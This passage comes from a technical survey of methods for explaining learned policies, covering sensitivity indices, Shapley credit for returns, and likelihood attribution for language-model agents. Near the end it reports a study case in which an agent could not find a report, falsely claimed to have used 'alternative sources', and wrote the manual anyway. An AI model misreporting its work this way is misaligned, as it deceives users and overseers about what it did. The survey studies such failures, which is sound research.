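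Polynomials also fit sudden changes poorly. In *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024) studied how iron oxide clogs the steam generators of a nuclear plant over 50 years. One simulation takes about five hours, so they fitted polynomials in seven inputs to 1,000 runs. The resulting indices spiked whenever operators cleaned the equipment, which they attribute to the polynomial fit. A second measure they calculated directly from the simulations had no such spikes. Policies that switch abruptly between manoeuvres could produce similar artefacts.

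### Indices at each moment

The simplest extension to trajectories is to calculate separate indices for every time step. For the toy policy they are:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| First-order index of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First-order index of x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Total index of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Total index of x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

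The first input fully determines the first action, but affects the third only in combination with the second input. Indices computed at each moment can show changes that an overall figure would hide. Jaber and colleagues learned something new about their simulator from such indices. The porosity of the deposits gained influence only after the water became more alkaline, and it then explained part of the variance that particle size had explained before.

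*Interoperability and computational framework for simulating open channel hydraulics* (2020), which analyses a model of the Gironde estuary in France, objects to separate indices for each step because those at neighbouring steps largely repeat one another. It adds that measurements at single moments can miss features of the dynamics. For example, if an input makes a car turn half a second earlier without changing the shape of the turn, the separate indices show influence at many steps but do not identify the shift in timing.

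Alexanderian and colleagues object that indices computed at different moments are not on the same scale. Each index is a share of the variance at its own moment, so an input that explains much of a tiny variance looks more important than one that explains a little of a large variance. They demonstrate this on a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. The index of the damping rate grows over time, even though the movement and the variance are both dying out. They regard most of this growth as an artefact.

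The cholera model is a more realistic case. It follows the number of infected people in a population of 10,000 for 250 weeks, with eight parameters that vary by up to 10 per cent around typical values. The birth and death rate seems to be a major influence near the end, when the variance is at most of order 1, but it hardly matters earlier in the epidemic, when the variance is of order 100,000.

Small variances also make indices harder to estimate. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) calculates indices for each action and step of a learned policy. It shows that the sample size needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of polynomial terms and inversely proportional to the smallest variance among all actions and steps. The steps at which a policy hardly varies can therefore determine how many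 samples the whole analysis needs.

### Weighting each moment by its variance

The usual remedy is to add up the variances before dividing. If D(t) is the variance of the action at time t, and Dᵢ(t) is the part due to input i alone, the aggregated first-order index is

Σ Dᵢ(t) / Σ D(t).

Each aggregated index is the average of the indices at the separate steps, weighted by the variance at each step. Over the three steps of the toy policy, x₁ alone contributes 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, x₂ alone contributes 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the interaction contributes 4. The total is 11, so the aggregated indices are 5/11, 2/11 and 4/11. A plain average would give 1/2, 7/30 and 4/15. Weighting increases the interaction's share because the interaction occurs at the step with the largest variance. The aggregated total indices are 9/11 for x₁ and 6/11 for x₂.

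Several groups arrived at this index by different routes. *Multivariate sensitivity analysis to measure global contribution of input factors in dynamic models* (Lamboni, Monod and Makowski, 2011) deals with models in ecology and crop science. It uses principal component analysis, which describes a set of curves by a few typical patterns of variation, then analyses the variance of each pattern and combines the results into one index per input. The patterns are also informative separately. For a driving policy, one pattern might describe how sharply the car turns and another how early it turns.

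In *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2014), Gamboa, Janon and colleagues started from the covariance matrix of the whole output, whose diagonal contains the variance at each time. Their aggregated index for an input is the share of the sum of these variances that is due to that input. Their example is another weight on a spring, recorded at 800 moments. The indices computed separately for each moment oscillated so quickly that the ranking of the inputs kept changing. The aggregated index was 0.21 for the stiffness of the spring, 0.08 for the mass, 0.06 for the initial stretch and close to zero for the damping.

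These first-order indices add up to only 0.35, so interactions account for about 65 per cent of the summed variance. Ranking inputs by their first-order indices can mislead, as it does for the initial stretch. The stretch scales the entire movement, but without knowing the mass and stiffness, we cannot tell which side of its resting point the weight will be on late in the movement. Knowing only the stretch therefore does little to predict the weight's position at that point, although changing the stretch would change the whole trajectory.

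Alexanderian and colleagues argue for indices that account for history, and they treat time as continuous. They integrate the variance due to an input from the start to time T, then divide by the integral of the total variance over the same period. The total index has the same form. They do not integrate the separate indices for each moment, because each of those is divided by the variance at that moment, which changes over time. With the integrated indices, the birth and death rate in the cholera model ranks as unimportant.

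They also tested whether the ranking was useful. When they kept the four parameters with the largest aggregated indices uncertain and fixed the others, the model still gave nearly the right distribution of infections throughout the epidemic. When they instead kept the two parameters that seemed important at week 250, the distribution was right only near the end. Their theory explains why the first choice worked. If one fixes a group of inputs at values drawn at random from their range, the expected squared error divided by twice the summed variance equals the group's total index, so fixing inputs with a small total index causes little error on average.

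However, the index captures "history" only in a narrow sense, because its integrals contain the variance at each moment but not the covariance between different moments. Covariances make the index easier to compute, since strongly correlated curves need only a few patterns and therefore only a few polynomial fits, but they do not affect its exact value. Shuffling the time steps or reversing the sign of every second action leaves the index unchanged. A policy that steers left twice therefore gets the same indices as one that steers left and then equally far right, although only the second roughly restores the car's heading. Kernels, which assign weights to pairs of moments, can make the index depend on the order of the actions.

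Gamboa and colleagues present this insensitivity as a strength. They require the index to stay the same when the output is rotated or reflected, and prove that, among indices of the same general form, only the plain sum of variances does. This requirement makes sense for a point in space, where the choice of axes is arbitrary, but is harder to defend for a trajectory, whose steps have a fixed order.

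They also consider an index that uses the covariances, by multiplying with the inverse of the covariance matrix. They prefer the plain sum because the inverse is hard to estimate and the result can be uninformative. In the toy policy, for example, this index gives one third each to x₁, x₂ and their interaction, and it would do so for almost any other coefficients in the plan.

Weighting by variance also assumes that moments with more variation matter more. This is reasonable for the number of people with cholera, but questionable for a robot. Suppose the commanded position of a robot's hand has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres while it reaches for a cup and 2 millimetres while it closes on the handle. Each moment of the reach then counts 2,500 times as much as a moment of the grasp. If an input affects only the grasp, its aggregated index will be close to zero even if it determines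 whether the robot drops the cup. An engineer can multiply each action by a weight that reflects its importance, but the analysis does not supply these weights.

### Random noise as an input

For a stochastic policy, part of the variation comes from the policy's random choices. Kouye, Mazo and colleagues (2023) address the same problem in random models of epidemics in *Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis*. They treat the random numbers inside the simulation as another input, so the output becomes a deterministic function of the parameters and the noise. The variance then divides into parts due to the parameters, the noise and their interactions.

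The total index can detect an influence that an explanation of the mean action misses, as with the car that steers 10 degrees left or right of an obstacle at random. If half of all situations contain the obstacle and the rest don't, the variance of the steering angle is 50. The obstacle has a first-order index of zero, because the average angle is zero with or without it. But its total index is 0.5, because for any fixed value of the noise, the obstacle determines whether the car swerves.

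Unfortunately, the total index of an ordinary input can depend on how the program uses its random numbers. Suppose a policy always steers 10 degrees left or right at random, whatever the colour of the sky. In one version, the noise alone determines the side. In another, each noise value gives one side under a blue sky and the other side under a grey one. An observer could not tell the two versions apart, since both steer left half the time under either sky. Yet if both colours are equally likely, the total index of the sky is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

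Kouye and colleagues prove that the first-order indices of the ordinary inputs and the total index of the noise are the same for every version of the program. The total indices of the ordinary inputs and the first-order index of the noise can differ between versions. For robot policies that refine random noise into actions, an ordinary input's high total index may therefore reflect how the network processes the noise rather than any change in the probabilities of its actions.

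### A turbulence model trained by reinforcement learning

*Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence using Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues, 2026) applies Sobol indices to a learned policy with continuous actions. Weather and climate models divide the air into cells that are too large to resolve small eddies, so a formula called a closure represents the effect of these eddies on the larger flow. In the Leith closure, the eddies act like additional friction, whose strength depends on a coefficient. Guan and colleagues trained a policy to adjust this coefficient during a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence.

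Many agents, spread evenly over the simulated area, share the policy. They all observe the enstrophy spectrum, which measures how much swirling motion the flow contains at each scale. Scales are labelled by wavenumber, from low values for large structures up to the cut-off for the smallest structures the grid can represent. Every ten simulation steps, the agents choose new coefficients. Their reward is high when the spectrum is close to that of a much more detailed simulation. Training used only five snapshots of that simulation. With the trained policy, the coarse simulations reproduced the frequency of extreme vortices better than they did with two classical closures.

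The indices treat each entry of the spectrum as an input and the coefficient as the output. Guan and colleagues calculated first-order and total indices, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for four flows whose cut-offs are at wavenumber 15, 61 or 127. They concluded that the policy responds most to the low wavenumbers, then to those near the cut-off, and only slightly to those in between. They think this makes physical sense because the large structures contain more than 92 per cent of the kinetic energy, and the smallest resolved structures exchange energy and enstrophy directly with the missing eddies.

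In a separate analysis, the policies also received five local measurements of the flow, which had first-order indices near zero. Guan and colleagues inferred that the policy does not depend on these measurements and removed them from the inputs. First-order indices alone do not justify that inference. In the third action of the toy policy, for example, x₁ has a first-order index of zero but a total index of 4/5. The decision to remove the measurements has better support, since policies with and without them reproduced the distribution of vortices about equally well. This shows that the measurements are unnecessary for good performance, but the earlier policies may still have used them.

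The same analysis weakens the finding about the cut-off. For most of the policies with local measurements, Guan and colleagues report that low wavenumbers dominate and high ones play no major role. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because this analysis covered different policies and used only first-order indices. Comparing the first-order and total indices at the cut-off would show whether the high wavenumbers act mainly through interactions, but Guan and colleagues do not discuss this.

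A bigger gap is that Guan and colleagues don't report the ranges from which they drew the inputs or the number of samples, though they name the software package they used, SALib. If they gave the low wavenumbers wider ranges, this alone could have raised those wavenumbers' indices. If they drew each entry independently, many of the sampled spectra may have had shapes that no real flow produces. The ranking is plausible, but it cannot be reproduced or fully interpreted without this information.

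The study also explains only the step from one spectrum to one coefficient. In the tests, the policy made a million successive decisions, each of which affected the flow it observed next. The indices do not show which features of the flow influenced this sequence of decisions.

### A single drive and a rare emergency

Explaining variance does not explain why one particular trajectory occurred. Sobol indices depend only on the policy and the input distribution, so they are the same for all four of the toy policy's plans. In the plan (2, 0, −3), the two inputs cancel at the second action, but each still has an index of one half for that action, as it does when both inputs push the action in the same direction. An engineer investigating why a car hit the kerb would learn only which inputs generally make its steering vary.

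Narrowing the range to variations of one image brings the analysis closer to a single event. Fel and colleagues do this by fading patches of the image, but the result still has no sign. They therefore offer a variant that multiplies the total index by +1 or −1, depending on whether hiding the patch lowers or raises the score. Signs matter for the turbulence policy because it sometimes chooses negative coefficients, which return energy from the small eddies to the larger flow instead of draining it. The indices do not show which wavenumbers lead it to do so. They are also undefined for a policy whose action never varies, because the total variance is zero.

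Variance is also a poor summary of rare extreme actions. Suppose a car responds to traffic with small speed adjustments that have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. In one of every 10,000 situations, independently of the traffic, a pedestrian steps into the road and the car brakes by a further 10 metres per second squared. The adjustments have a variance of 0.25 and the emergency braking has a variance of about 0.01. The pedestrian therefore has an index of only 4 per cent, despite causing every emergency stop.

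The analyst can instead explain whether an extreme event occurs. If the output is 1 when the car brakes by more than 5 metres per second squared and 0 otherwise, the pedestrian's index rises to practically 1. Jaber and colleagues take a similar approach to severe clogging, with a threshold of 70 per cent. They replace the yes-or-no output with a score that decreases gradually as clogging falls further below the threshold, so that near misses also provide information. They then measure how strongly each input is related to that score. Studying rare events still takes many samples, because 10,000 randomly chosen situations would contain, on average, only one pedestrian.

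## The view that the consequences of the actions should be explained

People who use a learned agent often care less about its actions than about their consequences, such as whether a car arrives or hits something on the way. An input can change the actions without changing the consequences. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe an agent that plans the shortest route through a city. At one junction it turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, but both routes are equally short, so the sign affects the turn but not the length of the journey. An input can also change a robot's grasp only slightly but determine whether it drops the cup.

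Some wrong actions also reduce an agent's performance more than others. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a small grid and takes its horizontal and vertical coordinates as inputs. In one square, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than the vertical one does. However, it also raises the probability of the worst move, and the two coordinates contribute equally to the agent's performance.

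### The outcome game

Reinforcement learning measures consequences by the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present onward, often with less weight on later rewards. In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues attribute the expected return to the inputs. In this outcome game, v(S) is the expected return from a situation s if the agent knows only the inputs in S whenever it is in s, and knows all its inputs everywhere else. In s, the agent takes each action with the average probability that the full policy gives it across situations with the same values for the inputs in S. The environment responds as usual and the agent behaves normally elsewhere, so any change in the return must come from what the agent does in s.

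Their road-sign example has a second junction. After turning right at the 10-mile junction, the car reaches the 2-mile junction, where the sign points left and a left turn takes it to its destination. Each action has a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the 10-mile junction and 9 from the 2-mile junction. A left turn at the 10-mile junction would also lead to the destination in two actions. A wrong turn at the 2-mile junction takes the car off the map and ends the journey with a return of −1.

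As before, Agent A relies on the direction alone, while Agent B can use either input. Their expected returns and Shapley values are:

| | Both inputs | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit of direction | Credit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-mile junction, either agent | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-mile junction, Agent A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2-mile junction, Agent B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

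At the 10-mile junction, the direction gets half a point of credit for Agent A's turn, but none for the return. At the 2-mile junction, an agent that turns at random gets 9 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages 4. Agent A therefore loses 5 points without the direction, and the direction gets all the credit.

The credit also depends on the reward the designer chose. If arriving earned 100 instead of 10, the direction's credit at the 2-mile junction would be 50. The framework allows consequences other than the return, so an engineer who cares about collisions can use the probability of a collision instead.

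### Averaging actions or drawing one

Beechey and colleagues work out outcome values only for discrete actions. For continuous ones, they suggest using the agent's average mean action from the continuous policy game and leave the details to later work. This substitution can give an input misleading credit. At the 10-mile junction, an agent with discrete actions and no sign turns left or right at random and arrives either way. With continuous steering, the two turns average out to straight ahead, as they did at the obstacle, and the explanation could credit the sign with preventing a crash that only the averaging caused.

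The analyst can avoid this by drawing one of the situations that match the known inputs and using the policy's action there. Beechey and colleagues propose this kind of sampling as an approximation for discrete actions, where it gives the same expected return as averaging the probabilities. For continuous actions the two procedures can differ, as the toy policy shows. Suppose the car hits the kerb if its three steering corrections add up to more than 5, which happens only with the plan (2, 2, 3). The credits for a collision are:

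| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (2, 2, 3), averaged actions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plan (2, 2, 3), drawn actions | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Plan (2, 0, −3), averaged actions | 0 | 0 |
| Plan (2, 0, −3), drawn actions | 1/8 | −3/8 |

If neither input is known, the average plan is (0, 0, 0), which is safe, although one in four of the real plans hits the kerb. Averaging the plans therefore hides the risk that x₂ = −1 removes. Sampling whole plans instead accounts for that risk, so x₂ gets credit for making a collision less likely.

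### Mistakes that the agent can undo

An input can also get little outcome credit because the agent recovers from losing it. Beechey and colleagues give an example on a grid where each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. From the starting square, the best route is one move east and three moves north, for a return of 6. Without either coordinate, the agent moves east with probability 1/7 and otherwise hits a wall, so it needs seven attempts on average and its expected return is 0. The vertical coordinate alone raises the probability to 1/3 and the expected return to 4, while the horizontal coordinate alone is enough for the full 6. The horizontal coordinate therefore gets a credit of 4 and the vertical one 2.

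One square further east, the right move is north. An agent given neither coordinate still makes this move with probability 6/7, and a mistake adds only one step. Losing both inputs lowers the return from 7 to 6.83. Here the vertical coordinate has a credit of about −0.17. An agent given only this coordinate can't rule out that it is still in the starting square, so it is more likely to make a useless move east.

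These credits depend on how long the input is missing. If the agent lacked its coordinates only for its first attempt in the starting square, its expected return would be 5.14 instead of 0. The credits also depend on the environment. Suppose a car that took the wrong turn at the 2-mile junction could drive back and try again, which would take two actions. Without the direction, Agent A would make one wrong turn on average, so its return would fall from 9 to 7. The direction's credit would drop from 5 to 2, although the policy would be the same.

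The effect can be extreme for a lane-keeping car. The car almost never receives the same camera image twice, so removing an input "whenever the agent is in s" removes it for a single decision, which lasts a fifth of a second. A steering error of 0.84 degrees moves the car sideways by less than a centimetre in that time, according to the formula of Ghalan and colleagues. The next image shows the drift, and the network can correct it. The lane markings might therefore get almost no credit for a completed lap in any of the nearly 1,300 decisions, even if the car would leave the road without them.

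A near-zero credit correctly reflects that losing the lane markings for one frame does little harm, but it doesn't show that the car can do without them. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also proposed a global version that removes an input in every situation. They had driving in mind, where road markings may contribute a little almost everywhere, while the sight of a pedestrian matters greatly in a few places. In a small grid, the global credits were 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. The global version can detect that a car depends on lane markings, but it doesn't show when they mattered. Removing the markings for a second or two would be a compromise between removing them for one frame and removing them everywhere.

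### Outcomes and predictions of outcomes

Many agents estimate their expected return, and several researchers have applied Shapley values to these estimates. Beechey and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, the prediction game. Here v(S) is the predicted return, averaged over the situations the agent visits that match the known inputs. Removing an input changes the prediction but never the agent's behaviour.

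In the road-sign example, the predicted return is 8 at the 10-mile junction and 9 at the 2-mile junction, so it is 8.5 if the sign is missing. Either the direction or the distance is enough to tell the junctions apart, so each gets an attribution of −0.25 at the 10-mile junction and +0.25 at the 2-mile junction. At the 10-mile junction, the sign therefore lowers the predicted return without affecting the actual return.

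A game of noughts and crosses shows the opposite case. The agent plays crosses, and both it and its opponent play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the return is always zero. In one position, the agent must take the bottom-centre square to stop the opponent from completing a line. The opponent's two marks get the largest outcome credit, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. In the prediction game, all nine squares get zero because the predicted return is zero in every position.

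The two credits can have opposite signs. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and it loses a point for each wrong guess. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. The clue's outcome credit is positive because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction credit is negative because the code could still be AB or BA, while a clue of zero would have left only BB.

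The three kinds of credit also differ when averaged over all the situations the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's average prediction credit is always zero, just as the −0.25 and +0.25 at the two junctions cancel. The same holds for credit for the probability of an action. Outcome credits need not cancel, and those of Agent A's direction input average 2.5 over the two junctions. Beechey and colleagues are unsure what an average outcome credit means, but unlike the other two averages, it can at least be used to tell useful inputs from useless ones.

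### Approximating outcome values

Exact outcome values require a great deal of computation. The agent behaves slightly differently for each combination of a situation and a subset of inputs, so the analyst must estimate a separate expected return for each one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these separate calculations with three neural networks.

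One network learns how the policy acts when some inputs are missing. It receives a situation in which an impossible value marks each missing input, and is trained to reproduce the full policy's action probabilities. Since it cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the missing inputs, its best output is the average of the policy's probabilities across them, which is what the outcome game requires. Another network estimates the expected return. Its inputs include the situation to be explained and the subset of known inputs, so it can cover every combination of the two. It can learn from new runs or from the agent's earlier experience.

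The remaining network outputs the Shapley values. For randomly chosen subsets S, it learns to make the credits of the known inputs add up to v(S) − v(∅). The subsets follow a distribution under which the exact Shapley values give the best fit. A final correction makes the credits add up to the right total by dividing any remaining difference equally among the inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 situations, which is small enough for exact calculation despite having 256 × 53 = 13,568 combinations. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. An error just under that limit would mean that a credit is typically wrong by almost 0.1, so very small credits are unreliable. Errors also accumulated, since networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

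They then tried versions with 24 to 36 inputs, the largest of which had at least 280 billion situations. Training the network for outcome credits took about 560,000 to 680,000 updates, and the larger games did not need more. But its final loss rose from 0.16 in the smallest of these games to 0.76 in the largest. This loss measures only how well the credits fit the estimated returns, and exact values could not be computed for comparison. The return network is not proven to converge, and its loss did not settle, so they stopped training it after a fixed number of updates. The experiments show that the computation is feasible at this scale, but the accuracy of the credits remains unknown.

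Drawing one matching situation at random for each update, instead of training a network to average over missing inputs, may reduce computation further. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for explanations of actions and was as accurate as using exact averages. All the experiments used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but estimating how often the agent visits each situation is still hard when observations are continuous.

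### Forecasting error and the social interaction score

Analysts can explain some consequences without rewards or a simulator. Self-driving cars, for example, use forecasters that predict where nearby people and vehicles will go. Analysts can compare each forecast with the recorded path and attribute the error to the forecaster's inputs. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues did this in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) to find out whether forecasters use neighbours' movements, as the designers had claimed.

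One study of trajectory forecasting calculated Shapley values of the forecasting error, giving an input positive credit if it reduced the error. It removed a neighbour by cutting the connection between the neighbour and the target in the forecaster's graph of the scene, as if the neighbour had never been there. It removed the target's own past by replacing it with the track of someone standing still. It used these methods because a zero or an average value would still give the forecaster some information.

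Neighbours change from scene to scene, so averaging the credit of "neighbour 3" over a dataset makes no sense. Makansi and colleagues instead take the highest credit of any neighbour in each scene and average these maximums, calling the result the social interaction score. They use the maximum because usually only a few neighbours affect the target's path, and averaging over all neighbours would hide their effect.

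The maximum also has weaknesses. If one neighbour has a credit of 0.3 and another has −0.5, the score for that scene is 0.3, even though the neighbours together make the forecast worse. In a crowd, small random errors can also push the highest credit above zero. Makansi and colleagues therefore added a randomly chosen agent to each scene and compared its credit with that of the real neighbours.

They tested three forecasters from 2020 (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and their own variant of Trajectron++, which can treat each neighbour separately. They used three standard benchmarks: ETH-UCY, with 1,536 pedestrians; the Stanford Drone Dataset, with more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists and other road users; and nuScenes, with over 1,000 driving scenes. They added SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players and the ball, because players constantly react to one another.

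On the three benchmarks, the target's own past received by far the most credit. The social interaction score was close to zero, and real neighbours scored about the same as random ones. In basketball, neighbours received clearly more credit than random agents. During one counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed more to the forecast than the target's own past. A simpler test, which removes all neighbours at once, led to the same conclusions. The table shows the distance between the recorded end point and the closest of several forecasts. These distances are comparable only within a row.

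| | Trajectron++ with neighbours | Without | Variant with neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset | 2.05 | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SportVU | 5.31 | 8.98 | 5.22 | 11.18 |

Makansi and colleagues concluded that the forecasters used only the target's own past on the benchmarks, which is slightly too strong. Removing neighbours left Social-STGCNN's distance errors on ETH-UCY unchanged but slightly lowered the probability it gave to the recorded paths. More importantly, forecasts can change even when the error doesn't, because a neighbour can shift a forecast without making it better or worse. The results do show that neighbours hardly improved these forecasts. The basketball results also suggest that the benchmarks were partly responsible, since the same designs learned to use neighbours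 when there was more to gain from them.

Later forecasters seem to benefit more from neighbours. In *Snapshot* (2024), a study of pedestrians in city traffic, removing the positions of surrounding agents increased the final error by up to 4 centimetres, while removing the map increased it by about 20. *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scoring method of Makansi and colleagues to a forecaster for the Waymo driving dataset. The map received the most credit, followed by traffic signs and lights, neighbours, and the target's own past. Removing the part of the network that processes neighbours raised the average error from 0.85 to 1.03, while removing the part that processes the map raised it to 1.25.

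The low rank of the target's own past is surprising. Liu and colleagues explain that the past is largely redundant when the map is available. But Shapley values divide the credit for shared information between the inputs that carry it, so redundancy should lower the map's credit too. Another possible reason is that their forecaster saw only one second of past movement and had to predict the next eight. The claim that forecasters ignore neighbours holds for particular models and benchmarks from around 2020, but not for forecasters in general.

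### Credit that depends on what really happened

Credit for forecasting error depends on the recorded path as well as the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a pedestrian will step one metre to the left if someone is approaching and walk straight ahead otherwise. If the pedestrian moves one metre to the left, the approaching person reduces the error from one metre to zero, for a credit of +1. If the pedestrian moves one metre to the right, the approaching person increases the error from one metre to two, for a credit of −1. If the pedestrian moves half a metre to the left, the error is half a metre with or without the approaching person, so the credit is zero. The forecaster, its inputs and the approaching person's influence on the forecast are the same in all three cases.

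This dependence is useful for deciding which sensors or data improve a forecaster, because an input that changes the forecast without improving it has no value, but it is a drawback for explaining what the forecaster did. Averaging over many scenes does not remove the problem, since positive and negative credits can cancel. The same applies to a driving policy if an analyst attributes the difference between its steering and a human driver's. The credit then depends partly on what the human did, and nobody can calculate it for a new drive until a human has driven the same road.

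## The view that the likelihood of the action taken should be explained

Language-model agents act by writing text. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent writes a tool call, which names a program and supplies arguments such as a reservation number. The agent's input is a history of instructions, stored memories, tool results and its own earlier steps, and this history grows with every step.

Most of the quantities in the previous sections do not suit such actions. A cancellation and a refund have no average, and the difference between them cannot be measured in degrees, so a mean action or a variance has no obvious meaning. Explaining an action's consequences would require a reward and often a rerun of the task, and a rerun could cancel real flights. But a language model assigns a probability to every action it could write, so one can instead explain the likelihood of the action the agent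 took.

The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and computes each token's probability from all the text before it. For an action y with tokens y₁ to yₘ and a history H, the log-likelihood is

log p(y | H) = Σ log p(yₜ | H, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The log-likelihood of the action taken is a single number, however long the action is. The analyst obtains it by running the network once on the recorded text, without sampling new actions or simulating the environment. Suppose a tool call has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, so its log-likelihood is −1.02. Without a certain email in the history, the second token's probability falls to 0.01 and the log-likelihood to −4.93. The email contributes 3.91 to the log-likelihood, all through the second token.

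Researchers first used this approach for models that answer questions from documents. *ContextCite* (2024) deletes random sets of sentences from the documents and computes the probability of the original answer after each deletion. It then fits a linear model whose weights show how much each sentence matters. In one example, it used 32 such deletions for 98 sentences. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores individual prompt tokens by a log ratio of probabilities. Neither method uses the order in which an agent received its information.

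### Temporal gain

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, build their method on that order. They split the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user message, a thought or a tool result. They give the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and each time compute the log-likelihood of the action a that the agent eventually took. The temporal gain of component i is

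gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

A large gain means that the action became much more likely when that component arrived.

Within the components that have large gains, Qian and colleagues score individual sentences. Let L(all) be the log-likelihood given the history up to and including the component. A removal test measures how much the log-likelihood falls without sentence s, and a sufficiency test measures how close s alone comes to the full history:

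Drop(s) = L(all) − L(all without s)

Hold(s) = L(s alone) − L(all).

The sentence's score is the sum of the two, which simplifies to L(s alone) − L(all without s) because L(all) cancels. Ranking sentences by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by the average of their marginal contributions when added to an empty history and when added last. The score therefore resembles a Shapley value computed only from orderings in which the sentence comes first or last.

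Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories from agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the same model to compute the likelihoods. They designed seven of the tasks themselves and took one from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent behaves well in four of the trajectories and does something undesirable, without triggering an error, in the other four.

In one of the undesirable cases, a family financial assistant is instructed to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop and later reports that the laptop helped earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop has the largest gain, and its highest-scoring sentences contain the account of the money earned and the user's conclusion that good tools can pay for themselves. Qian and colleagues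 infer that the agent generalised too far from a single success.

In another case, an agent has to write a training manual based on a report that it cannot find. It claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes the manual anyway. The user's request, which described the report's main findings, has the largest gain of any input, including the search results. This attribution contradicts the agent's account of what it did.

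Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. To compare sentence-level methods, Qian and colleagues kept only the sentences that all five had marked. The table shows how often at least one of these sentences was among a method's top one, three or five.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal plus sufficiency | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
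| Removal only | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

The experiments also included a gradient method, but it ran out of memory on long cases, so its results are not comparable. The scores in the first column correspond to 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the combined score's advantage may come from only two components. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who could not see which sentences the model had used.

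### Two documents with the same answer

The temporal gains add up to the total change in log-likelihood from the first component to the last, because the intermediate values cancel. Each gain is a component's marginal contribution in the order in which the components arrived. The Shapley value averages such contributions over all orderings.

This matters when components contain the same information. Suppose an agent has to report the code of a safe, and documents A and B both contain the code. The log-likelihood of its answer is −6 with neither document and −1 with either or both. If the agent reads A first, the scores are:

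| | Document A | Document B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Temporal gain gives all the credit to whichever document the agent reads first. This correctly shows when the answer became likely, but not that the other document would also have sufficed. Removal gives no credit to either document, just as it gave none to the two lane markings that showed the same bend. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) prefers Shapley values for paying publishers whose pages a search engine uses in its answers, because two publishers with the same facts would earn almost nothing under removal.

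Qian and colleagues' sentence score also handles this case reasonably well. If A and B are single sentences, each gets −1 − (−1) = 0, so both useful sentences rank above an irrelevant one, which gets −6 − (−1) = −5.

Information can also be redundant because the model learned it in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses removal scores to separate this case from reliance on the context. It converts the positive scores into shares and attributes a passage's content to the model's own knowledge if the passage gets less than an equal share. If no passage has a positive score, the rule attributes the content of every passage to the model's own knowledge. This would include the safe's code, although the answer has a log-likelihood of only −6 without the documents.

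Redundant evidence can also hide a harmful influence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an airline task in which the user authorises two bags, but the history also contains an outdated preference for four. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B correctly chooses two. When they remove the authorisation, it chooses four, and when they remove the outdated preference as well, it chooses two again. Removing only the outdated preference from the full history would not have changed the choice, so that test would have missed the preference's influence.

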